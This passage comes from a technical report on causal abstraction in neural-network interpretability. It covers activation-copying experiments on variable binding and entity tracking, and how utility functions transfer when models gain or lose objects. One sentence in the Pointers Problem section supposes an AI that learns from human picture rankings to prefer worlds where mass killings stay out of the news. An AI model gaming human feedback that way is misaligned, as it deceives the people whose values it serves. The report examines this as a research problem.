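| School science | Gemma-2 2B | 76% (88%) | 88% (94%) |
| School science | Llama-3.1 8B | 74% (84%) | 88% (99%) |

Every question has four options, so the position in the source always exists in the base. Mueller and colleagues also exclude texts that the model answers incorrectly. In two-digit addition, accuracy was much lower for the variable that records whether to carry a one, at 35% for Gemma and 65% for Llama in the best layer. These problems all have the same form, so matching the form of the texts doesn't guarantee that the model uses the proposed variable.

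Another of the benchmark's tasks has sources with very different structures. The base is a prompt such as "Paris is on the continent of", and half the sources are random Wikipedia sentences that mention a city. Copying the continent should change the answer only if the base asks about the continent. In the best layer, the same method's accuracy ranged from 64% to 85% across two models and three attributes (continent, country and language), compared with 53% to 62% for copying whole vectors. The base and source have little in common, but both mention a city, so a city's attributes are available in each.

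### Chains and pointers

Inputs can differ in the number of calculation steps they require as well as in length. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on 17-line programs. A program might include the lines k = 2, j = k and w = j, and end by asking for w. Finding the answer takes one to four steps, and the remaining lines are distractions. After training on 450,000 programs, the network answered more than 99.9% of new ones correctly.

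The researchers matched tokens by their place in the chain, regardless of which lines they were on. In this example, the 2 has depth 1, the k on the right of j = k has depth 2, and the j on the right of w = j has depth 3. However, in the main experiment the source was a copy of the base with a different number at the start of the chain, so both programs had the same steps, and a token of depth 3 existed in both or in neither.

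Copying showed that the network used these steps only for some programs. In chains of two or more steps that started on the first line, the number went straight to the end of the program in an early layer. In most other programs, it moved along the chain to some extent, although in chains of four steps the signal disappeared after depth 2. Wu and colleagues explain that the network first learned to guess from the early lines and later built a general method on top of this. A high-level model with a variable for each step would therefore describe some runs better than others, even though each step is visible in the text.

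They also found that one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, took part in both the second and third steps. This resembles the way a program can use one instruction for several created variables. In a further experiment, they copied only parts of the vectors. This succeeded in 92.17% of cases for the parts that represent numbers and 87.08% for the parts that represent variable names.

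Sometimes the value we copy is a reference to something else in the text. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and mainly reports results for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Suppose beer comes first in the base story and coffee second, and the question is about the character with the coffee. In the source story, the characters appear in the opposite order with new drinks, so the answer is tea, which comes first.

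The researchers copied the vector at the final colon, just before the answer. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which isn't the correct answer to either story. In those layers the vector held a pointer to the first drink, and the model followed it in the base story. This is strong evidence for a separate variable, because copying the answer itself could not have produced "beer".

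But every story has two characters and two drinks, so a pointer from the source always has a target in the base. If the source had three drinks, a pointer to the third would have no target in a base with only two.

Prakash and colleagues report one kind of pair that doesn't match. The base question is about a character who isn't in the story, so the correct answer is "unknown", and the source story includes that character. After copying, the model should then name a drink. Both stories have two characters, so the copy replaces one character with another and never adds a third. They used this test to trace where information about the character, object and drink travels, and then tested the detailed high-level model on other pairs.

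A second experiment shows that an intervention may have to copy one value to several places. The base story states that one character can't see the other's actions, and the source states that the character can. Copying the source's vectors for that sentence at layers 10 to 23 changed the answer, as did copying those for the question and answer after layer 31. Between these ranges, only copying both sets changed the answer. The researchers infer that the model stores two copies of a reference and has to match them. In a story with more such sentences, we would also have to determine which copies belong together.

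### Longer lists of entities

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how nine models retrieve entities across ten tasks as a text mentions more of them. If a text includes "Ann loves pie", a model might answer "Who loves pie?" by finding Ann through her position in the list of entities, through the word "pie", or through a direct pointer to her. Earlier research on short lists had found that models use position. In longer lists, position became unreliable in the middle, and the models also relied on the other two mechanisms. A causal model that combined all three predicted the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

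This matters for unmatched pairs because each mechanism requires the base to contain something different. Suppose we copy a reference to the eighth person from a list of ten into a list of five. A reference by position has no target in the shorter list, but a reference through "pie" has one if somebody there loves pie, and a direct pointer to Ann has one if she is on the list. So whether the base contains the variable depends on how the model represents it. A model that mixes mechanisms might also switch to another when one fails. These predictions are ours, and testing them requires a base and source of different lengths, not just lists whose length varies from pair to pair.

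Recent experiments often deliberately keep the entities the same. *Slot Machines* (2026) uses lists of six characters and asks who came after a particular one. To change the answer from Bob to David, the source input swaps Alice with a character two places later. The paper uses a swap rather than a replacement so that everything the model might look for stays in the text. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (2026) studies boxes whose contents change, but with only a single swap. It leaves larger sets of entities, and operations that add or remove objects, to future work.

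Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, come closer to removing a variable. They identified a signal in CodeLlama-13B that seems to mark an object as present, and erased it for an object described as being in a box. The model stopped naming that object, but it also stopped naming another one, and it usually still listed as many objects as before. In about one error in ten, it listed objects in the order they appeared in the text.

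The researchers suggest that the model tracks the number of objects separately from their identities. Unlike in the strip, the number of objects in the language model can apparently be inconsistent with their lengths. An abstraction of the model might therefore need separate variables for the number and the objects, and a rule for what happens when an intervention makes them inconsistent. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from analyzing errors after one kind of intervention.

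### High-level models that depend on the input

If a network uses different variables for different inputs, we can let the input determine which high-level variables are active. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger did this in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* for GPT-2 small, which they trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They compared several high-level models, each with one intermediate variable, which could be one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total.

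Up to layer 4, they could locate each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could locate only the total. Between those layers, the models with a partial sum were only partly accurate. The most accurate of these used X + Y, probably because the network processes its input from left to right and has no access to Z when it processes Y. The model that computes the total in one step was perfectly accurate in every layer, but it is trivial because it doesn't explain how the network calculates the total.

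A combined model divides the inputs into groups and uses a different high-level model for each. Variables from the other models get a null value, which works like the absent value ⊥. In the paper's example, the groups depend on the size of X:

| X | Active variable | Example input | Value | Remaining step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | X + Y | 2, 5, 4 | 7 | Add Z = 4 |
| 4 to 6 | Y + Z | 5, 2, 4 | 6 | Add X = 5 |
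| 7 to 10 | X + Y + Z | 8, 1, 2 | 11 | None |

In this example, copying the value 7 for X + Y from the first input into the second changes nothing, because the output ignores that variable when X is 5. Nothing changes either if neither input uses the variable. But if we copy the null value of X + Y from the second input into the first, the output has to add null and 4, and the definition gives no result. The combined model therefore covers runs in which a variable is inactive, but it doesn't specify what happens when we copy that variable's null value into a run that uses it.

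To choose the groups, Pîslar and colleagues tested every high-level model on every pair of inputs, with each input in the pair serving once as the base and once as the source. A pair scores 1 if both interventions succeed, 0.5 if one does, and 0 if neither does. A group's faithfulness is the average score of its pairs. An algorithm ranks the inputs by how many successful pairs they belong to and adds them to a group as long as the group's faithfulness stays above a chosen threshold. It keeps the largest group that any model can explain, then repeats the process on the remaining inputs. It assigns any leftover inputs to the trivial model. In an illustration with eight inputs and a threshold of 40%, one model explained five inputs with 45% faithfulness, and another could explain none of the other three.

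The strength of an explanation is the share of inputs it assigns to models other than the trivial one. Strength trades off against faithfulness, because assigning every input to the trivial model makes an explanation perfectly faithful but reduces its strength to zero. Combining models improved this trade-off. In the addition task, at layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the required faithfulness was 90% or more, but not when it was 80%.

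In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions with two truth values, an "and" or an "or", and up to three negations, giving 64 possible inputs. In one comparison at layer 10, single causal models explained at most half of the inputs with 100% faithfulness, while a combined model explained 75%. Another combined model explained 88%, while each of its component models explained less than half. At 80% faithfulness, every model explained all the inputs.

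However, faithfulness here depends only on pairs within the same group. If the 88% (56 inputs) were divided equally between two models, there would be 756 pairs within the two groups and 784 pairs between them. The score would exclude the 784 pairs between groups, which are exactly the pairs in which each input uses a variable that the other lacks. The 100% figure is therefore compatible with any result for those pairs.

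The algorithm also chooses the groups after seeing which interventions succeed, then reports accuracy on the same interventions. It produces a list of inputs for each model, not a short rule to test on new inputs, such as "use X + Y if X is at most 3". Even so, the results show that an average over all inputs can hide a subset on which a high-level model works perfectly.

### What accuracy on matching pairs establishes

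An accuracy figure is an average over a population of input pairs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends stating the distribution of inputs and interventions, because changing either changes the claim. For example, swapping each high-level variable with probability 0.1 is a much milder test than swapping each with probability 0.5.

The experiment with drinks succeeded in all 80 cases. If those cases were a random sample, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 95.5% to 100%. This is strong evidence that the result is reliable for stories with two characters and two drinks, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a pointer to a third drink.

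In the strip example, suppose a program is right when both strips contain L₂ or neither does, and wrong when only one does. Its accuracy is 100% on matching pairs but 55% on all pairs. The same errors for L₃ would give 81% on all pairs, because in most pairs neither strip contains L₃. The program would still fail every time L₃ has to appear or vanish. Researchers should therefore report the four cases separately.

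If the base has no place for the copied value, the combination may be unlike anything in training, and the intervention might fail for that reason even if the high-level model is correct. Matching pairs avoid this mismatch, so they are a reasonable first test of where a variable is, but they can't establish that an abstraction correctly describes how variables are created and removed.

Some work from 2026 relaxes the matching between inputs, mostly by letting the texts differ in form. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) copied activations between sums and calendar questions in Llama-3.1-8B. They found that the model answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Copying the relevant part of the last token's vector at layer 18 from "6 + 8 =" into another question about months should therefore produce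 "February". This kind of copy gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, it was about as accurate as the model normally is on such questions.

Copying from questions about months into sums gave the predicted number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large. The model never answered with a month. It had often calculated the right sum even when it got the calendar question wrong. For questions such as "twenty months after October", copying into a sum revealed the correct number (30 in this example) in 63% of interventions.

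The calendar questions need a conversion step that the addition problems lack, so the two calculations have different structures. But both contain the sum, which is the variable the researchers copied. The experiment shows that a variable can be the same in very different texts, but not what would happen if we copied one that only the calendar questions have.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) reduces the need for carefully chosen pairs. The researcher lists the possible answers and states how copying should change them, instead of writing a complete high-level model. The method then learns from random pairs of comparable texts and the network's own answers. On one multiple-choice task with Gemma-2 2B, it reached 90.8% accuracy, versus 91.4% for training on selected pairs with known answers. The selected pairs therefore added little, at least for questions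 that all have four options.

They also include a rule for variables that don't matter in the base. If the base asks which language people speak in a city, copying in another city's continent should leave the answer unchanged. This is the "leave the base alone" rule from the strip, except that here the continent still exists but is irrelevant to the question. Their method was less accurate on this task than the one that learns a rotation from selected pairs.

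A further experiment changed the option labels. When the source had digits and the base had letters, the model chose the source's answer position on the base question in 92.4% to 95.8% of pairs. When the base had digits, it did so in 45.3% to 49.3%, although it answered 95% of questions with digits correctly. Muratore and Mathis conclude that the copied signal represents the position regardless of the labels, but that the model doesn't rely on it alone when the base has digits. An alignment can therefore work in one direction and fail in the other, so tests of unmatched pairs should cover both directions.

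We know of no published test that copies the position of an option into a question without that option, but it would be easy to run. We could take the position "fourth" from a question with four options and copy it into a question with three. If the model ignores a position that the base question lacks, its answer should not change. If it uses the nearest option, it should choose the third. If the copied vector contains the letter as well as the position, the model might name a letter that isn't on the list. As a control, we could ask the model for the fourth of three options without copying anything. If it responded the same way, the result would be less likely to come from the unusual combination of vectors.

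## When a utility function survives the translation

Tests of an alignment compare predictions, but using the low-level model to pursue a goal stated in the high-level one also requires translating the goal. Value transfer does this by composing the utility function U with the abstraction map τ, so U∘τ gives each low-level state the utility of the high-level run it maps to. For example, if U counts the objects that will survive the next step, U∘τ gives the strip 110110 the value 2.

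### When both models recommend the same act

Suppose the abstraction equation τ(P(a)) = Q(ω(a)) holds for every act a that somebody could choose. To find the expected value of U∘τ after act a, we group the low-level states by the high-level run h that τ maps them to. Every state in a group has the value U(h), and by the equation the group's total probability is the probability that the high-level model gives to h. Therefore

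Σₛ P(a)(s) · U(τ(s)) = Σₕ Q(ω(a))(h) · U(h).

Each act has the same expected utility in both models, so the same acts are best in both, as long as every high-level option under consideration matches an available act. The proof assumes that the expected utilities exist. It works without a fixed list of variables because h can be a whole run with any number of objects.

If the equation holds only approximately, we can measure the error by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of runs. If this distance is ε, we can turn one distribution into the other by moving a total probability of ε between runs. The utilities of any two runs differ by at most the range of U, its maximum minus its minimum, so the two expected utilities differ by at most ε times the range. If they differ by at most δ for every act,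 choosing by the high-level model loses at most 2δ of expected utility, because the model's estimate can be δ too high for the chosen act and δ too low for the best one.

The earlier program, whose only information is that the strip has two objects of length 2, predicts that filling cell 3 will leave one survivor with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, for an average of 5/3. In 110110, filling cell 3 leaves one. The distance is 2/3 and the number of survivors ranges from 0 to 2, so the bound on the error is 4/3. The actual error is 5/3 − 1 = 2/3.

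This error can change which action the program recommends. Suppose the alternative to filling cell 3 is to flip a coin and remove the second object on heads, which leaves 1.5 survivors on average. The program recommends filling the cell, although in 110110 this is worse by half an object.

### Sums over created objects

The bound depends on the range of U, which may be infinite if U adds up a value for each object and the program can create any number of them. If the program is wrong with probability ε about whether 1/ε objects will appear, its expected total is wrong by 1, however small ε is.

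With twice as many objects, the error can reverse a choice. Suppose act A creates one object for certain. Act B creates two million objects with probability one in a million and otherwise none, but the program predicts that B never creates any. Its predictions for B are off by a distance of only one in a million. If each object is worth 1, the program rates A at 1 and B at 0, but B's true expected value is 2.

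The total can even be infinite. In the coin-flipping program from the start of the report, n heads followed by tails has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. If the program starts with one object and doubles the number at each head, each possible n contributes 1/2 to the expected number of objects, so the expected number is infinite. A low-level system that runs the same way but stops after 40 heads produces 21 objects on average, even though the total variation distance between the two is 1/2⁴¹, or less than one in two trillion.

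Limiting the number of objects restores the bound, but the bound may be too weak to be useful. A strip of a million cells can hold 500,000 objects, so the distance would have to be below two in a million to keep the error in their expected number below 1. We could instead cap U, but then objects beyond the cap would make no difference to an agent that follows U.

We propose a better measure, which counts the objects that differ between the models. We assign probabilities to pairs of low-level and high-level runs so that each run's total probability across pairs equals its probability in its own model. Within each pair, we match objects that have the same value. If each object raises or lowers U by at most c, and the expected number of unmatched objects is d, the expected utilities differ by at most cd. For act B, d is 2, so this measure detects the error that total variation misses.

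We can also compare acts without computing total utility. *The Pointers Problem* notes that an agent needs to know only how utility changes with the variables its acts influence. If two acts affect three strangers differently and leave everyone else alone, we can ignore everyone else, even if the model implies infinitely many people. This requires matching each person in one run to the same person in the other, and it doesn't help if the acts affect infinitely many people differently.

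### Absent variables and states with no description

U also needs a rule for variables that don't exist. Suppose someone wants objects to be long, and an act would remove the lone object from 110100, leaving 110000.

| Rule for absent lengths | 110100 | 110000 | 000000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the lengths, counting absent ones as 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Average the lengths, leaving out absent ones | 1.5 | 2 | Undefined |
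| Average over three places, counting absent ones as 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |

Removing the object is an improvement only under the second rule, which also gives no value to an empty strip. The causal model doesn't determine which rule is right, because all three use the same predictions.

The zero point for each object's utility matters too. With a fixed list of variables, adding 1 to each variable's contribution raises the utility of every state equally, so it doesn't affect any choice. When the model creates variables as it runs, adding 1 to each favours states with more objects. For example, if the objects are blocks of 1s and utility is their total length, 111100 is better than 101010, by 4 to 3. If we add 1 for each object, 101010 is better, by 6 to 5.

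Some low-level states may have no high-level description. Suppose a cell can melt, so that it is neither full nor empty, and τ is undefined for any strip with a melted cell. We could give all such strips a constant utility k. If p is the probability of melting after an act, and v is the expected utility if nothing melts, then the act's expected utility is (1 − p)v + pk. If p is the same for every act, k makes no difference to which act is best. But if p differs between acts, k can change which act is best. Suppose U is the number of survivors, which is at most 2. If k is 3, melting a cell is better than any other outcome, and if k is 0, it is as bad as having no survivors.

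### Finding the valued objects in a new model

A change of model can leave nearly every state without a description. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives the example of a system trained to produce diamond. Its programmers use an atomic model of physics and label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The system then develops a model with protons, neutrons and electrons, in which atoms are no longer basic objects. It may find no carbon atoms in the new model and become indifferent among all the outcomes it considers likely. Its choices would then depend on the tiny remaining probability that carbon atoms exist somewhere as basic objects.

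Suppose the system gives the nuclear model a probability of 99.9%. One act would make a tonne of diamond if that model is right, another would make a gram if the atomic model is right, and each would make nothing otherwise. The system chooses the second act, because it values the tonne at zero.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* examines an idealised agent with vast computing power that considers only universes made of basic atoms. When the agent sees evidence of nuclear physics, its simplest explanation is that an enormous computer, made of atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and controlling its camera. The agent then tries to make diamond outside the simulation. Arbital observes that assigning a constant utility to all other kinds of universe leads to the same behaviour as assigning them zero probability. No act can change what the universe is made of, so this is the case above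 in which p is the same for every act.

We would like the system to conclude that nuclei with six protons are the carbon atoms it was counting. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and reports that nobody has a candidate formula for it. One suggestion is to search the new model for anything that fits a structural description, such as units that each bind to four similar units in a tetrahedron. Another is to look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Soares suggests that the system could infer a description of what the programmers labelled and reapply it whenever the model improves, but expects this to require a better understanding of models with several levels.

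A utility function can handle a changing number of objects if it picks them out by description. The description "an unbroken row of full cells" picks out every object in a strip of any length, and the utility function can then sum over them. It is harder to know whether the description still picks out the right things in an unfamiliar model. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) states the goals in one set of terms and models the environment as an arbitrary computer program, so any correspondence between the two may be convoluted and full of edge cases.

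A commenter on Arbital's page objects that the problem arises only from writing the goal directly into a particular model. If a system learns what "diamond" refers to from its perceptions, its beliefs about the word should change along with its beliefs about physics. This is a good reason not to write goals in terms of basic atoms, but the learning method would still have to find the referent in a new model, so the difficulty would then lie in the method.

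### De Blanc's method when the number of objects changes

De Blanc's method finds a map φ from new states to old ones without using a description of what is valuable. In each model, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other after action x, and a table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Both models have the same actions and sensor readings. The method also uses a map φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse of φ.

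1. Start with random values for φ and φ⁻¹.
2. From each new state, translate to the old model with φ, take action x there, and translate back with φ⁻¹. Compare the result with taking x in the new model. In symbols, compare φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ with T₁ˣ.
3. Make the same comparison in the other direction, and compare the sensor readings as well (A₀φ with A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ with A₀).
4. Add up the Kullback–Leibler divergences, adjust the maps to reduce the total, and repeat until no small adjustment helps.
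5. Apply the old utility function through φ.

The corridor example also works as a test of a change in the number of objects, if we relabel it. Let the agent's position stand for the number of objects in a box, so that moving right adds an object and moving left removes one. The sensors report only whether the box is empty, full or in between. The agent thought the box could hold three objects, but it can hold four. De Blanc's tables stay exactly the same, and so does the best map the search found. If each object was worth 1 in the old model, the translated values are:

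| Objects in the box | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value through φ | 0 | 1 | About 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

Three objects were worth 3 before the agent learned about the extra space and are worth 2 afterwards. The agent still prefers more objects to fewer, so it chooses correctly when outcomes are certain. But it now prefers a fair coin flip between two and four objects, worth about 2.25, to a guaranteed three. Under the original utility function, the two options would be equally good.

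The method matches a full box with a full box. This is right if the agent wanted the box full, but wrong if it wanted three objects. For the corridor, de Blanc considers it a stretch to say the agent should stand one step short of the right end. The corresponding answer for the box is to keep three objects, which is what an agent that wanted three should do. The search can't distinguish these goals because it uses only the structure of the two models, not U. It also can't handle a program with no limit on the number of objects, because it needs finite tables.

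Researchers have also used relations to connect models whose features can lack a value. A relation can link one state to several others or to none. In both directions, the probability of any set of states must be no greater than the probability of the set of all states linked to it. If following the links from a set to the other model and back returns exactly the original set, that set and its linked set must have the same probability.

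For the box, we can link the states that φ connects. "Empty", "full" and "in between" then keep their probabilities, but the probability of "one object" may change, because following the links to the new model and back gives "one or two objects". A utility function that depends only on whether the box is full therefore transfers, while one that counts objects may not. This rule is more conservative than φ, which gives every state a definite value. It requires any state with no links to have probability zero, so it doesn't cover new kinds of state that actually occur. It also compares only probabilities, so we would have to check it separately for each act.

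### Concepts that two models must share

None of this guarantees that the new model contains what the old utility function refers to. *The Pointers Problem* describes a dilemma in which an AI that uses a person's own model may predict badly, but one that uses a better model may have nothing that corresponds to the variables the person cares about. The person's judgments can't supply the missing correspondence. If the AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking, it may learn to prefer worlds where mass killings stay out of the news. It also can't learn from people's behaviour how much they value the happiness of those they can't affect. U∘τ scores the low-level state itself rather than how it appears to people, but somebody first has to supply τ.

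In the earlier example, Alice and Bob have different latent variables, and the observables X₁ and X₂ are independent given either one. Alice's variable is a natural latent if, in addition, X₁ alone determines it and so does X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem then guarantees that her variable is a function of Bob's. A natural latent exists only when the observables share some quantity exactly and are independent given that quantity, or when this is approximately true.

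To test the theorem on created objects, let X₁ be the strip now and X₂ the strip one step later. The natural latent is then X₂ itself, the complete pattern of surviving objects. This is because X₁ determines X₂, so the two are independent given a variable only if that variable fixes X₂. A varying number of objects causes no difficulty, because the pattern is a single variable with many possible values.

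The number of survivors can be determined from either strip, so any latent variable that Bob might use must determine it too. Bob's latent variable isn't guaranteed to determine the original number of objects. Both 110001 and 110000 become 110000, so it might not record the lone object. Bob could still count the objects in X₁, but he couldn't do the same for something that nobody observes directly, such as a stranger's happiness. To get a guarantee for each object separately, the agents would have to agree on a pair of observables for every object that might appear.

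In the approximate version, Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits of entropy, or remaining uncertainty. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, finds the median result, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. By the theorem, the coin's bias leaves at most twice that, or about 0.12 bits.

A small uncertainty doesn't guarantee a small error in utility. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that two million objects exist, and Bob's variable carries no information about whether they do, the uncertainty is only about 0.00002 bits. But that possibility adds 2 to the expected total. An unbounded utility function therefore causes the same problem here as it did for total variation.

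Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) has a similar aim. According to *Condensation*, a review of the theory, ordinary information theory studies how to encode information when we have to encode all of it. Condensation instead sorts the information so that we can answer typical questions by retrieving small parts, as *condensation and relevance* explains. The central claim, in the words of *elementary condensation*, is roughly that "there is a right answer" to which concepts are in the data, and that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on those concepts.

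Such a representation might suit created variables. We could store an entry for each object in the strip, with its position and length, and add one when a new object appears. If two agents agreed on the entries, they would agree about what exists. They would still need to check that the entries stay matched after an act that merges two objects, and they could still disagree about whether to add or average the lengths.

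### Whether causal consistency is enough

The argument that a correct causal summary is enough for value transfer has four premises:

1. What a person wants is a function U of runs of their high-level model.
2. The map τ sends each low-level state to the run that correctly describes it.
3. For every available act, the two models agree about the probabilities of high-level runs.
4. The person wants the act with the highest expected utility.

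It follows, by the proof at the start of the section, that we can choose acts for the person using U∘τ and the low-level model.

Causal consistency supports only the third premise and is stronger than necessary. For example, someone who cares only whether the strip has any objects may still choose the right acts using a program that gets the objects' number and lengths wrong.

The second premise needs separate support. Suppose two identical lamps each have a switch, and U is 1 if the left lamp is on. A map τ that swaps the lamps and their switches passes every causal test and meets the earlier section's conditions on alignments, but U∘τ is 1 if the right lamp is on. We have to identify the left lamp in some other way, such as by its position.

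One objection to the first premise is that people may value distinctions that the causal model drops. Even an exact abstraction can merge states that have the same effects. For example, 110001 and 110000 have the same future, so a model built to predict that future can merge them, but someone who values the lone object while it lasts would not value them equally. Similarly, a person might prefer an original painting to a copy that has all the same effects.

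*Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) gives an example in which an exact abstraction changes which of two actions looks better. In the detailed model, their expected rewards are 1.115 and 1.1. The abstraction replaces the reward with a simpler one and keeps its values in the same order, but the expected rewards become 0.40 and 0.45. This can happen because a coarse reward, with values such as "some" and "none", doesn't record how large the reward is.

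One reply is to add everything the person values to the high-level model as extra variables. An exact abstraction then has to preserve the distinctions that matter to the person too. This works, but only if we already know what the person values, so causal consistency doesn't help us find out.

U∘τ also doesn't help with distinctions the person has never considered. Arbital gives the example of carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. A map that identifies carbon by its six protons counts carbon-14 as carbon, although nobody working with the atomic model ever decided that it should. Similarly, once we understand minds as collections of parts, we have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the parts of a human mind. U∘τ still assigns a utility in such cases, but that utility depends on a choice made by whoever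 defined τ.

Arbital suggests that a system should ask people about ambiguous cases. A test in *Utility-Based Abstraction and Categorization* (2013) could help show when it needs to ask. For each action, we calculate the lowest and highest expected utility that the missing detail allows. If one action's minimum is higher than every other action's maximum, that action is best whatever the detail is.

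For example, suppose one act on the strip leads to the list of lengths (5) and another leads to (2, 2). Somebody values each full cell at 1 and might add a bonus if cell 1 is full, which the lists don't record. If the bonus is 1/2, the first act is worth 5 to 5.5 and the second 4 to 4.5, so the first is better wherever the objects are. If the bonus is 2, the ranges are 5 to 7 and 4 to 6, which overlap, so we need to know where the objects are before we can choose.

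## Objects that split, merge or vanish, and values about particular things

Wanting a good painting on the wall is a general value, because any of thousands would do. If someone instead wants the portrait their grandmother painted, that is a particular value. Only that portrait will satisfy them, and a better one would not make up for its loss.

A general value is a utility function U(h) of a run h. It can depend on lengths, positions or any other property, but not on which object has them. A particular value is about an object that exists now. To apply it to a run, we also need the set C of that object's counterparts in the run, so it has the form U(h, C). The abstraction map τ gives h but not C, so value transfer covers a particular value only if the high-level run also records the counterparts.

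Suppose someone empties cells 1 and 2 of the strip 110011, waits a step, and fills them again. The strip ends as it began, so under a general value that depends only on the final strip, this act is equivalent to doing nothing. But a person who valued the original left object may think it is gone and a copy has taken its place.

Filling cell 3 of 110110 gives 111110, which merges the two objects into one. A utility function that counts objects falls from 2 to 1, but one that equals 1 if the left object survives and 0 otherwise has no definite value without a rule for survival. If an object survives as long as its cells stay full, both objects survive. If it has to remain a separate row, neither does. If the merged object keeps the name of one of the old objects, only that one survives. Flipping a coin and removing the left object on heads is worth 1/2, while filling cell 3 is worth 0 or 1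 depending on the rule, so the rule determines which act is better even if everyone agrees about every cell.

### Counterparts in Lewis's theory

David Lewis developed a theory of such links for claims about what might have been in *Counterpart Theory and Quantified Modal Logic* (1968). He proposed that nothing exists in more than one possible world. You exist only in the actual world, but other worlds may contain counterparts of you, which resemble you closely in important respects and more closely than anything else in their worlds does. "You could have been a dancer" means that some counterpart of you is a dancer, and "You are necessarily human" means that every counterpart of you is human. Philosophers have since extended the theory to time, as Sider (2006) notes in *Beyond the Humphrey Objection*, so we can treat the strip before and after an act like two worlds.

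Lewis does not require counterparts to match one to one. The table gives an example of each possibility, using the rule that an object's counterparts are the objects that share the most cells with it.

| Possibility | Example in the strip |
|---|---|
| One object has two counterparts | 111110 becomes 110110 |
| Two objects share a counterpart | 110110 becomes 111110 |
| An object has no counterpart | 100110 becomes 000110 |
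| The relation holds in only one direction | 110111 becomes 111111. The merged object is the left object's counterpart, but its own counterpart in the old strip is the right object, which shares more of its cells. |
| The relation does not carry over along a chain | 110000 becomes 011000 and then 001100. Each object shares a cell with the next, but the first and last share none. |

Sharing cells is only one possible rule. Lewis's counterpart relation depends on similarities in many respects, weighted by their importance, and his theory does not supply the weights. Someone who values a ship for its timber can therefore disagree with someone who values it for its shape about which later ship is its counterpart.

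Saul Kripke objected that Hubert Humphrey, who lost the 1968 US presidential election, would not care whether somebody who merely resembled him had won in another world. The objection seems even stronger for values, because the owner of the grandmother's portrait does not want a lookalike. One reply is that resemblance can include context as well as appearance, so we can give most weight to who painted the portrait and where it has been since.

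The theory also shows how easily we can misstate a value about a particular thing. Suppose we want the left object to stay long, and write this goal as "every counterpart of the left object has length at least 2". Removing the object satisfies the goal, because it leaves no counterpart that could be too short. Lewis accepts a similar oddity in his translation, by which everything actual necessarily exists, even if some actual thing has no counterpart in some world. For a goal, we can rule this out by also requiring at least one counterpart.

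If an object has several counterparts in a world, we still have to choose between "some counterpart" and "every counterpart". Ramachandran, who developed a rival version of counterpart theory, concludes that counterintuitive results appear inevitable once an object can have more than one counterpart in a world.

### Four ways a finer model can treat an object

The same possibilities arise when someone's model improves, even if nobody has acted. Suppose an air traffic controller assumes each blip on a screen is one aircraft, and wants the aircraft behind blip 1 to land safely. A better radar then shows what is there.

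| What the better radar shows | Whether the value transfers | What else we need to know |
|---|---|---|
| One aircraft | Yes | Whether blip 1 really came from it |
| Two aircraft flying close together | Only if both land or neither does | Whether the controller wants both to land, or either, or a particular one |
| One large aircraft that produced both blip 1 and blip 2 | Yes, but we may count it twice | Why the controller valued each blip's aircraft |
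| A false alarm | No, because there is nothing to land | Whether the controller's reason applies to anything else |

If there are two aircraft, the missing information can reverse a choice. Suppose the first plan is certain to land exactly one of them, and the second lands both with probability 0.6 and neither otherwise. If the controller wants at least one to land, the plans are worth 1 and 0.6. If only a double landing counts, they are worth 0 and 0.6. If each landing is worth 1/2, they are worth 0.5 and 0.6. But a third plan that landed both with probability 0.5 and neither otherwise would be worse than the second in all three cases, so we can reject it without asking the controller which case applies.

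If two blips turn out to come from one aircraft, how we should revise the values the controller gave them depends on the controller's reasons. Suppose the controller valued blip 1's aircraft at 100 and blip 2's at 150, based on estimates of how many passengers each was carrying. The new value should be the number of passengers actually on board, not the sum or average of the two estimates. We can revise the value this way because it was based on a general value placed on passengers. If the controller instead valued blip 1's aircraft because their sister was supposed to be on it, we have to find out where she is.

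A false alarm is the easiest case for choosing an act. No act can change whether an aircraft was there, so the utility of its absence doesn't affect the choice. The utility of an object's absence does matter in the strip, where an act can make the object vanish.

### Whether identity is what matters

Few people insist that there must be an answer to whether England was the same nation after 1066. Parfit (1971) argues in *Personal Identity* that questions about whether somebody is the same person can also lack an answer, and that this matters less than it seems to.

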